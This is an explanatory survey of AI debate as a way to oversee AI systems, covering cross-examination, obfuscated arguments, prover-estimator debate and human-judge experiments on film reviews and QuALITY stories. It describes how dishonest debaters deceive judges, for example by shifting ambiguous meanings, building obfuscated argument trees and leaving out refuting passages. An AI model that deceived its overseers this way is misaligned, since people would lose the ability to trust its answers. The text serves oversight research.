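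Many steps in real reasoning have no fixed rule that gives a single right result. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version of debate for calculations that involve chance. Alice states the probability that the next bit will be a 1. Bob either accepts it, in which case the procedure draws the bit and continues, or stops the debate and claims that the probability is inaccurate. The judge then tests that one probability with repeated samples. It takes about 250 samples to tell a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.7 with 95 percent reliability. This is more work for the judge, who still checks only one step.

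For contracts and most other everyday subjects, the steps are sentences, and the judge has to know what they mean.

### When a claim can change its meaning

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI researchers ran about physics puzzles in the second half of 2019. One puzzle was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

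In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered attention away from weak parts of the argument. The researchers therefore made each debate narrow round by round. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four sub-claims, in an argument of at most 250 characters, and raised objections to the other's argument. The next round covered only one of the disputed objections. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round.

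This gave dishonest debaters a new way to win. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does sink lower and displace more water, but this does not mean that the water level rises. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would raise the level, but it does not displace more. Neither meaning makes both steps true, but when the honest debater attacked one step, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that step true.

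The honest debater could explain the trick, but this was hard to do in 250 characters and did not reliably work. The judge also could not rule against every debater who was ambiguous, because at that length honest debaters were ambiguous too. Barnes and colleagues expect the problem to be general, since a small piece of an argument is likely to become ambiguous when it is separated from the rest. If so, narrowing a debate removes some of the context that the judge needs to understand the last claim.

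The halving method has the same difficulty when the intermediate results are too large for the judge to read. Suppose Alice only vaguely describes the state of a huge calculation at the start, middle and end of some stretch. Many exact states may fit her description of the middle, some consistent with the start and others with the end, but none with both. Bob knows the stretch contains an error, but he cannot say which half it is in because Alice has not committed to a particular middle state.

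Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to let a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making a statement, so its answers can't depend on which part of the argument is now under attack. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The copies cannot communicate with each other. If the answers from the dishonest debater's copies consistently define "the iceberg" as only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step about the water level. If they consistently include the air, the honest debater attacks the step about displacement. If the answers differ, the judge can see the contradiction.

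They call this *cross-examination*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use this name for pointing at a gate. Both procedures commit Alice to her answers before she knows which one Bob will challenge. In the circuit protocol, she writes down every value in advance. When there are too many values to write, copies of her that have not heard the rest of the debate can supply them on request. In the theory, this extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

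In a sample debate about prime numbers, the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to a claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10. Under cross-examination, the dishonest debater has to say whether "between" includes 5, and answers that it does not. The claim is then false, because 7 is the only prime in the range. Including 5 would have made the claim true, but the argument would then have counted 5 twice, since it had already been counted among the primes up to 5. The judge can settle the claim about this range without looking at any number above 10.

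Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised rules to imitate the effect of copying. In one version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. AI systems are much easier to copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it whether a proposition is true. The debaters then use its answer in the main debate.

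Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical cases but had two main worries. A debater might be so evasive that its answers never commit it to anything, though the researchers hoped the honest side could then show the judge the evasion. Training might also be unstable, because a debater would have an incentive to give answers that are consistent across its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same system.

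Their rules also give the judge the transcripts of all the rounds, not just the last claim. The judge should concentrate on the last round but may need the earlier ones to understand its claims. With arguments and objections from both sides, each round can reach about 1,000 characters, so a ten-round debate gives the judge about 10,000. This is far less than the whole tree of possible arguments, because the judge sees only the branch that the debaters followed. But the amount of reading grows with every round, while in the circuit protocol three values are enough at any depth.

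### What the last step demands of the judge

Some steps are easy to check even for a judge who does not understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference with three premises: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. The conclusion is that this free functor is unique. If the debaters dispute only the conclusion, a judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that it follows from the premises.

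The judge can check some steps without knowing what their terms refer to, but not others. If a proof contains the step $x^2-6x+11=(x-3)^2+2$, someone with school algebra can check it whatever $x$ stands for. To check the step "so the matrix $M$ is invertible", the judge has to know what $M$ is and what the earlier steps established about it. The second step is no longer than the first, so the length of a claim is a poor guide to how much context the judge needs to check it.

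A skilled debater can keep this context small by leaving out the details of a result unless someone disputes it. Suppose clause 41 lets a supplier leave after the period in Schedule C, and the producer argues that the schedule sets this period at zero days, so the supplier can leave at once. If the opponent disputes the zero, the judge reads the schedule. If the opponent disputes only the conclusion, the judge can accept the zero without reading the schedule. The opponent will dispute the step the judge is most likely to get wrong, so the honest side needs an argument in which the judge can check even the hardest step.

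Rohin Shah stated a condition of this kind in reply to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Every correct answer must have a tree of sub-questions in which a person can verify the answers at the ends of the tree directly and every other answer from the ones below it. The person must also never accept a wrong answer when the sub-answers are right. Debate requires only that such a tree exists and that the debaters can find it, while iterated amplification also requires the person to find it.

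Arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence may not fit this condition well. A buyer might conclude that a supplier is unreliable from 20 late deliveries, each of which has a plausible excuse. The opponent can defend any one of them, but that does little to show that the supplier is reliable. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge. Deciding how much the 20 deliveries prove together also seems to require seeing all of them.

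Demski argues that debate might work even if its link to factored cognition fails. In the version by Irving and colleagues, the judge has to accept claims about enormous calculations until someone refutes them, on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. Barnes and colleagues gave their judges a similar instruction. Demski finds this a strange way for a person to behave and proposes that the judge evaluate each new statement on its merits instead. He assumes that whenever an argument is bad, someone can explain why. He calls such an explanation a *defeater* and assumes that a bad defeater has a defeater of its own.

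In his example, the judge has found a $100 bill and asks two AI systems what to do with it. One suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the judge may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the judge's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge can weigh these claims because they are about the judge's own home, friend and colleagues, but a stranger could not tell which were true.

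Demski's judge needs more context, and his method also covers fewer questions. He says his argument naturally supports debate for NP but is unsure whether it extends to PSPACE. In the parity debate, a judge who has read 23 bits cannot directly check the claim that the total is even. If the gate Bob chose is correct, the judge's only reason to believe Alice is that Bob searched for a better objection and did not find one.

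Shah replied that Demski's assumption leads back to a tree of sub-questions, provided that, when the opponent concedes, the judge can accept without proof that the answer has no defeater. A checker does this when it accepts that a contract lacks a clause because the opponent has not produced one.

Demski and Shah also disagreed about scoring. In Demski's game, a debater gains one point for a convincing defeater and loses two when the opponent defeats the debater's own statement. If the penalty were only one point, a losing debater would always do better to lie than to concede, because the debate might end before anyone refuted the lie. Shah pointed out that this matters only if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, and in that case no scoring rule would let the judge tell honest debaters from dishonest ones. Demski admitted that he had not given much of an argument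 for his scoring. He still preferred to assume only that convincing lies are harder to find during training, not that they eventually run out.

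## Arguments whose faults are hard to locate

The judge in a debate can read very little because the opponent searches for errors in the argument. In OpenAI's physics debates, this search sometimes failed. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which every step looked plausible but at least one was wrong. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no fix for it.

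Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice argues that it is prime by picking a number $X$ and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. Bob can run a primality test and prove that the test is reliable, so he knows that one of her claims is false. If he could always tell which one, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, but nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

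Bob can only guess. If Alice halves the range in every round, they reach a single candidate after about a thousand rounds, and the chance that Bob has guessed right every time is less than one in $2^{1000}$. Alice claims that this candidate, a very large number, does not divide RSA-2048, and the judge does the division and finds that she is right.

The trick also works without number theory. To argue for a false claim $F$, Alice picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. She then defends each claim the same way with a new statement, so the number of claims doubles each round, and exactly one is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and neither debater knows which one is false, because that depends on statements that neither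 can settle.

In ordinary language, the dishonest debater follows a looser recipe. The debater picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The sub-claim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

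### Why the judge passes each step

Of the 1,024 claims, 1,023 are true, so a judge who checks one at random and never makes a mistake will accept the argument 99.9 percent of the time. Giving the judge more context would not help here, although it would help a judge who had missed an amendment to a contract. The debaters have all the context and can't find the false claim either, because finding it would take more computation than anyone can do.

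Bob can tell the judge that he has separate reasons to reject the conclusion, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says an error is unlikely, and another who says there must be one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

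Barnes and Christiano did not think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find the error means little. He could add that an error in his proof about the primality test should be easy to find. The judge could then treat an opponent's failure to find one as evidence for Bob's proof, without treating Bob's own failure as evidence against him.

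The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest ones had each reached about 30 sub-claims when less than half of the argument was written out. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four points (nearly 100 percent against 96). The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a sub-claim to side with the honest debater. An argument that needs 60 independent steps, each 99 percent certain, has only a 55 percent chance of being right.

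A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert who has worked on many physics problems may have only a feeling that a certain approach gets messy, which is hard to justify to a judge who lacks that experience.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws. Random checks would find them if the argument is small, or if it is robust, meaning that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

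### Arguments short enough to write out

One reply is to keep the argument small enough for the opponent to check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies the circuit protocol to arguments that Alice writes out in full, replacing the gates with steps that a person can judge. If the calculation takes $T$ steps, the honest side needs about $T\log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with $T$. Alice cannot use the RSA-2048 trick here, because she would have to write out more than $2^{1000}$ candidate factors.

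When people may disagree about a step, Alice states a probability, as in debates about calculations that involve chance. For example, if she excludes a study of caffeine and learning because it has a clear methodological flaw, she might say there is a 75 percent chance that a human rater would agree.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long calculation. The theorem therefore covers only calculations with limited sensitivity $K$, meaning that the probability of the final answer shifts by less than $K\varepsilon$ if every judgment's probability shifts by at most $\varepsilon$. The number of human judgments grows as $K^2$. In the worst case $K$ is about $T$, and the judge saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt T$. Even with $K=1$, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples under the constants in the published protocol.

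The larger restriction is that someone has to write out the whole argument. An AI system may reach an answer quickly through shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument a person could follow might be as long as the training data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers expanding only the disputed parts. Suppose the system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. Writing everything out would take a million steps. If Bob picks one of the system's steps and Alice explains only that one, they need about 2,000.

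But the obfuscated arguments problem then returns. Alice can give 1,000 answers when exactly one is wrong and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob has to expand all of them to be sure of finding it.

A possible remedy is to let Bob give Alice a related problem whose answer he secretly knows. In the RSA-2048 debate, he could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask her which half of the range contains a factor. If she cannot tell, the judge has no reason to trust what she says about the factors of RSA-2048. This approach works for only some kinds of problem.

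### Probabilities for the sub-claims

Bob can also defend himself without finding the error, by saying how likely each sub-claim is to be wrong. This is the idea of *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and Irving outlined in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

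Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for their answers. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that one. In each round, she wins or loses points depending on whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave before, and on whether she predicted the direction of any mismatch. The points at stake grow from round to round, and a human judgment settles the last round.

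Suppose Alice makes 100 sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, for which Bob's probability is off by only one percentage point. If she does the same in the next round, his probability will be off by only 0.01 percentage points. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains almost nothing.

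More generally, the proof shows that Bob can give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the true ones, using not much more computation than she does. The proof assumes that Bob has the same knowledge and methods as Alice. Irving noted that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot handle. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about $10^{89}$ for 99, so the guarantee is useful only when each round has few sub-claims.

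Alice can lose this game even when she is honest. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and her conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob can again give each a 99 percent chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. His probabilities then imply that her conclusion is certainly false, although each is off by only one percentage point. Alice earns almost nothing, as she did when she was lying.

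The guarantee for honest arguments therefore requires *stability*. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors are related. If the conclusion needs all 100 sub-claims, $\rho$ is 100. Without stability, training still discourages dishonest arguments, but the protocol also rejects true ones, which leads to *false rejects* (correct results that fail the check).

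Beth Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that she did not think this solved the examples in her original post. Those examples require telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which a rule that rejects both does not do. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs all of its steps. But she thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence.

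Brown-Cohen and Irving also consider independent evidence as a source of stability, but they ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent. Judging independence may need more context than judging each piece separately, because three studies can each look sound and still rest on the same faulty survey.

Training may also fail to reach the honest outcome that the theory predicts, even if a good strategy exists. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to play the two roles on questions about long passages. The models did not learn to argue truthfully, but exploited weaknesses in the probability estimates or settled into uninformative play. Results from models this small are weak evidence about current systems.

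### Picking a sub-claim at random

The protocol of Li and colleagues does not require Bob to find the error or estimate probabilities. Alice and Bob first agree on a rule for combining sub-claims. Alice then splits her claim into parts and answers each one, and her answers must support the claim under the rule. If Bob can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the rule and her answers, and the debate continues with that part. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last one.

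In their example, a social scientist's statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so at least 50 must support the assumption, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, and Alice must have misreported at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of exposing her. Ten such checks will expose her about 95 percent of the time.

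Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim. A single misreported paper is enough to make it false. Checking one paper at random has a one in 50 chance of finding the misreported one, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. Under the protocol, he can instead point out how sensitive her argument is, and she loses.

*Fractional block sensitivity* measures how hard a fault is to locate. A group of sub-claims is critical if changing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight $t_i\ge 0$, and the weights in every critical group must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$, is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. If Bob uses weights that achieve this minimum and picks one sub-claim at random, choosing sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of hitting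 any given critical group.

When Alice names 66 papers, every critical group includes at least 17 of them. Each of the 66 gets a weight of $1/17$, and the total is $66/17$, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. The same calculation for other numbers of papers shows how much the margin matters:

| Supporting papers, according to Alice | Fewest misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Fractional block sensitivity |
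|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

A certificate for the claim must include 50 papers, even if all 99 support it. Random checks need fewer papers because they allow a small chance of error and because Alice has claimed more support than she needs.

Bob also needs less context than in the circuit protocol, where he had to read everything and find the wrong gate. Here he can choose a paper without reading any of them, and the final judge may need to read only one. But someone has to know that the 99 papers are the right ones. If Alice left out 40 papers that contradict the claim, every paper Bob picks could still match her description. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that a decomposition is valid, but verifying a list of papers could require knowing the whole literature.

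### Five levels down

Each of the 99 sub-claims may itself need 99 sub-claims, and so on. If Alice's claim is false, some of her answers to its parts must be wrong, because correct answers would have given the correct conclusion. The wrong answers form a critical group, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The debate then continues with that false claim, and the same reasoning applies. After $d$ levels, the person judging the last claim finds it false with probability at least $1/\rho^d$.

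With $\rho=4$ and five levels, a single run has a one in $4^5=1{,}024$ chance of exposing a false claim, so about 3,000 runs would expose it 95 percent of the time. The full tree has $99^5$ claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion.

In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The guarantee in prover-estimator debate is weaker, because it holds only on average over many questions and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. An honest Alice always wins here if she can answer all the sub-claims and find a decomposition that is stable enough. But the two protocols cover the same class of problems, so this one also rejects true claims whose only arguments are too sensitive.

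Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every step in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and Bob and the judge together may ask for $m$ human judgments. However they choose their questions, there is a critical group at the bottom of the tree that they will touch with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. If the judgments in that group were different, the right conclusion would be the opposite, and they would usually not notice. To be right at least 95 percent of the time, they need

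$$m\ge 0.9\,\rho^d.$$

For $\rho=4$ and five levels, this is 922 judgments. If every conclusion needs all 99 of its parts, $\rho$ is 99 and the number of judgments rises to about 8.6 billion, which is 90 percent of the tree.

The result assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different, since otherwise one judgment could settle many of them. It also treats human judgment as a *black box*: the only way to learn how a person would answer a question is to ask. More powerful methods exist for calculations whose code the checker can inspect, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about how people judge would allow better protocols.

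### Conclusions that depend on every detail

The same limit applies without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single AI system because they doubt that two equally able systems, one of them truthful, will always be available. Their checker tests a sample of the human judgments that a calculation relies on. This works if the result would stay the same even with a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments wrong. Their most efficient version then needs a number of judgments proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many the whole calculation uses. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for all calculations. The checker has to check every judgment if the result depends on all of them.

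Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when judges are careless or uncertain, but it doesn't make a fragile conclusion easier to spot-check. Suppose a report that a 300-page contract contains no termination right rests on one judgment per page. One false judgment in 300 is enough to hide the clause. With five judgments per page, three false ones in 1,500 are enough, which is a smaller fraction.

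For such a report, the fractional block sensitivity is 300, so a few random checks will usually miss a clause on a single page. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that errors as small as misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Debate can still handle the contract, because an opponent can find the clause. A checker needs to see nearly everything only when the conclusion depends on every detail and no opponent can find the wrong one.

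Large computer programs can come close to this. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. In prover-estimator debate, Alice would have to support such code with many tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any single test. The tests make her argument more stable, but they mainly support the weaker claim that the program usually works. A thousand passed tests on typical inputs are good evidence for that claim, but much weaker evidence that the program never fails.

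## Experiments in which judges did not see the source text

Debate protocols end with a person judging one small claim, and their guarantees depend on the person judging it correctly. Researchers can test whether people do this by hiding a text from them, showing them short extracts, and measuring how often they are right about what the text says. Ought did this with film reviews in its last experiment. Other researchers later used short stories and let the judges read a whole debate instead of one step.

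### Film reviews judged one step at a time

Ought published its results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An employee read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with a few sub-claims, each supported by quotes from the review. A second person who had read the review added quotes meant to rebut each step of the argument.

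No judge saw the review or the whole argument. Some judges got one sub-claim, with at most 200 characters of quotes for it and 200 against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others got the main claim, with up to 400 characters of sub-claims and 200 characters of rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step. The main claim was accepted only if every step passed.

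Ought called these full arguments depth 2. For comparison, it tested each claim at depth 0, with no argument, and at depth 1, with quotes attached directly to the main claim. It built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. Depth-2 trees had about four steps on average. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in total.

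| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, not 49, so the columns do not cover exactly the same claims.

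Without an argument, the judges gave a median estimate of 50 percent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The quotes therefore seem to have given them some information about the review. But rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51 at depth 2, and the precision of 0.91 is based on only 11 accepted claims, one of which was false.

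Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data. These determined which of a step's judgments to use and how high that judgment had to be for a claim to be accepted. The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, and required it to be above 23 percent, so a single sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. Three other settings gave accuracies between 0.55 and 0.67, and two of them had a precision of only 0.60.

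A strict setting probably helped because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps their average estimate was above 50 percent, even when the claim was false. They also disagreed widely about the same step.

Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually let people check claims about whole collections of books, but it could not tell whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. Judges of main claims at depth 2 had slightly more text to read, which would have favoured depth 2.

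### Quotes that mean something else in context

To study the failures, Ought used a more ordinary setting, which accepted a tree if, for every step, the 25th percentile of the judgments was above 50 percent. This setting produced nine false accepts and 12 false rejects.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". A judge who read only these quotes could reasonably take the activists for teenagers. Other remarks in the review, such as that one activist is a college graduate, show that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but these remarks were hard to fit into a short rebuttal quote.

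Ought described the general pattern with probabilities. If $S$ is the false claim, $q$ the quote and $t$ the whole review, then

$$P(S\mid q)>0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1.$$

A judge can interpret a quote correctly and still misjudge the review it came from. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have corrected the impression when a 200-character quote could not. In other cases the correcting evidence was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quote contained it. This is harder for the checker than the amendment that cancels clause 41, because in that case an opponent can point to the amendment.

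Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false accepts. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

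The person writing the rebuttal could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and the review had no sentence stating what the argument lacked. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include claims, with their own supporting quotes and rebuttals, which would bring the method closer to debate.

These two cases need different remedies. Nobody could have learned the activists' age from the quotes, so the judge needed more context. But a more careful judge could have noticed the gap in the argument about the Chinese ban from the step itself, without the review. Ought counted ambiguous or figurative quotes as a cause of only three of the nine false accepts, and it often listed several causes for the same tree. So lack of context was probably not the main reason false claims passed.

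Lack of context also led to false rejects. One review included a paragraph on the small humiliations of a decent woman called Ruth, who finally snaps. The paragraph as a whole is favourable to the film, but it is hard to quote because no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the 12 false rejects, and mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight.

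The results may not apply to other claims. The same employees wrote the claims and the arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, though Ought discarded judgments from people who reported that this had given them extra information.

### Debates about unread stories

Most debate experiments with a hidden text use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The judge chooses between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Julian Michael, who led one of these experiments, explains why researchers use QuALITY in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers cannot easily measure whether people judge correctly when nobody knows the answer. With a story, someone who has read it can stand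 in for the expert, and someone who hasn't for the less informed judge.

In the earliest of these experiments, the 194 judges could see the story, but only for the 90 seconds they had to answer each question. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotes from the story. Judges who were also given the quotes did better than judges with only the story, but adding the arguments did not help further. Clicking on a quote showed it in the story, so judges who suspected it was misleading could read the text around it.

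The writers had not replied to each other, which might explain why the arguments didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and the quotes, 72.8 percent with arguments added, and 72.2 percent with counter-arguments added too. The differences were not statistically significant. These judges could already search the story and had quotes from both sides, so the arguments may have given them little new information.

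Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the entire story from the judges. Their 19 participants, most of them student debaters at New York University, served as both debaters and judges, so the experiment comes close to varying only context. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotes, and software marked the genuine quotes so the judge could trust them. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.

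In the baseline, called *consultancy*, the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. By the end of a debate, judges had seen an average of 3.5 percent of the story, or about 1,000 characters out of 27,700.

Advisers in consultancies quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8 percent on average), yet their judges were less accurate. An adviser defending a wrong answer could leave out the passage that refuted it, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote that passage. Advisers defending wrong answers deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

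This depends on the opponent finding the passage. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest side had left out important evidence from the story. Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, they had ended the debate after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, often reused quotes, and was bad at defending wrong answers when it was the only adviser.

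Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better debates from GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each turn, and another copy, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 78 percent after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time.

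Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was right 48 percent of the time without help (no better than chance), 54 percent after a consultancy and 76 percent after a debate. When given the whole story, it was right 92.5 percent of the time. This is the cleanest of these comparisons because the same model served as debater and judge, with and without the story, so only the context differed.

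### Compared with people who had read the text

| Debaters and judges | No text or help | One adviser | Debate | With the text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human debaters, human judges | about 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, GPT-4-Turbo judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

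Debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between the model's accuracy with no help and its accuracy with the story. The model still made about three times as many mistakes with debate as with the story.

The human judges seem to have come closer to the accuracy of people who had read the text, but neither experiment tested this directly. The 89 percent figure comes from QuALITY's original annotators, who answered a wider set of questions. Khan and colleagues expect that people with the story would have scored higher than 89 percent on the questions in their experiment. Michael and colleagues estimated 92.5 percent from how often the debaters, after reading the story, agreed with the official answer. The actual gap between human judges and people who had read the text could therefore be a few points larger than the table suggests.

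Khan and colleagues also tested what the judge model relied on. Its accuracy fell without verified quotes, because the side with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was true. The judge did much better with quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments, so free-form argument evidently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a debate easier to read with them.

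This result seems to conflict with the example of the activists in the film review, where quotes alone misled the judges. The results may differ because these debaters could quote more. Ought allowed 200 characters of rebuttal per step, while these debaters had three rounds of up to 150 words each and could answer a misleading quote with several others.

Even so, quotes were sometimes not enough. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen its quotes poorly. In 26 percent, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14 percent it required a large inference from the story. Better debaters would fix the first problem but might not fix the others. A judge who needs an overall impression of a story may need to read most of it.

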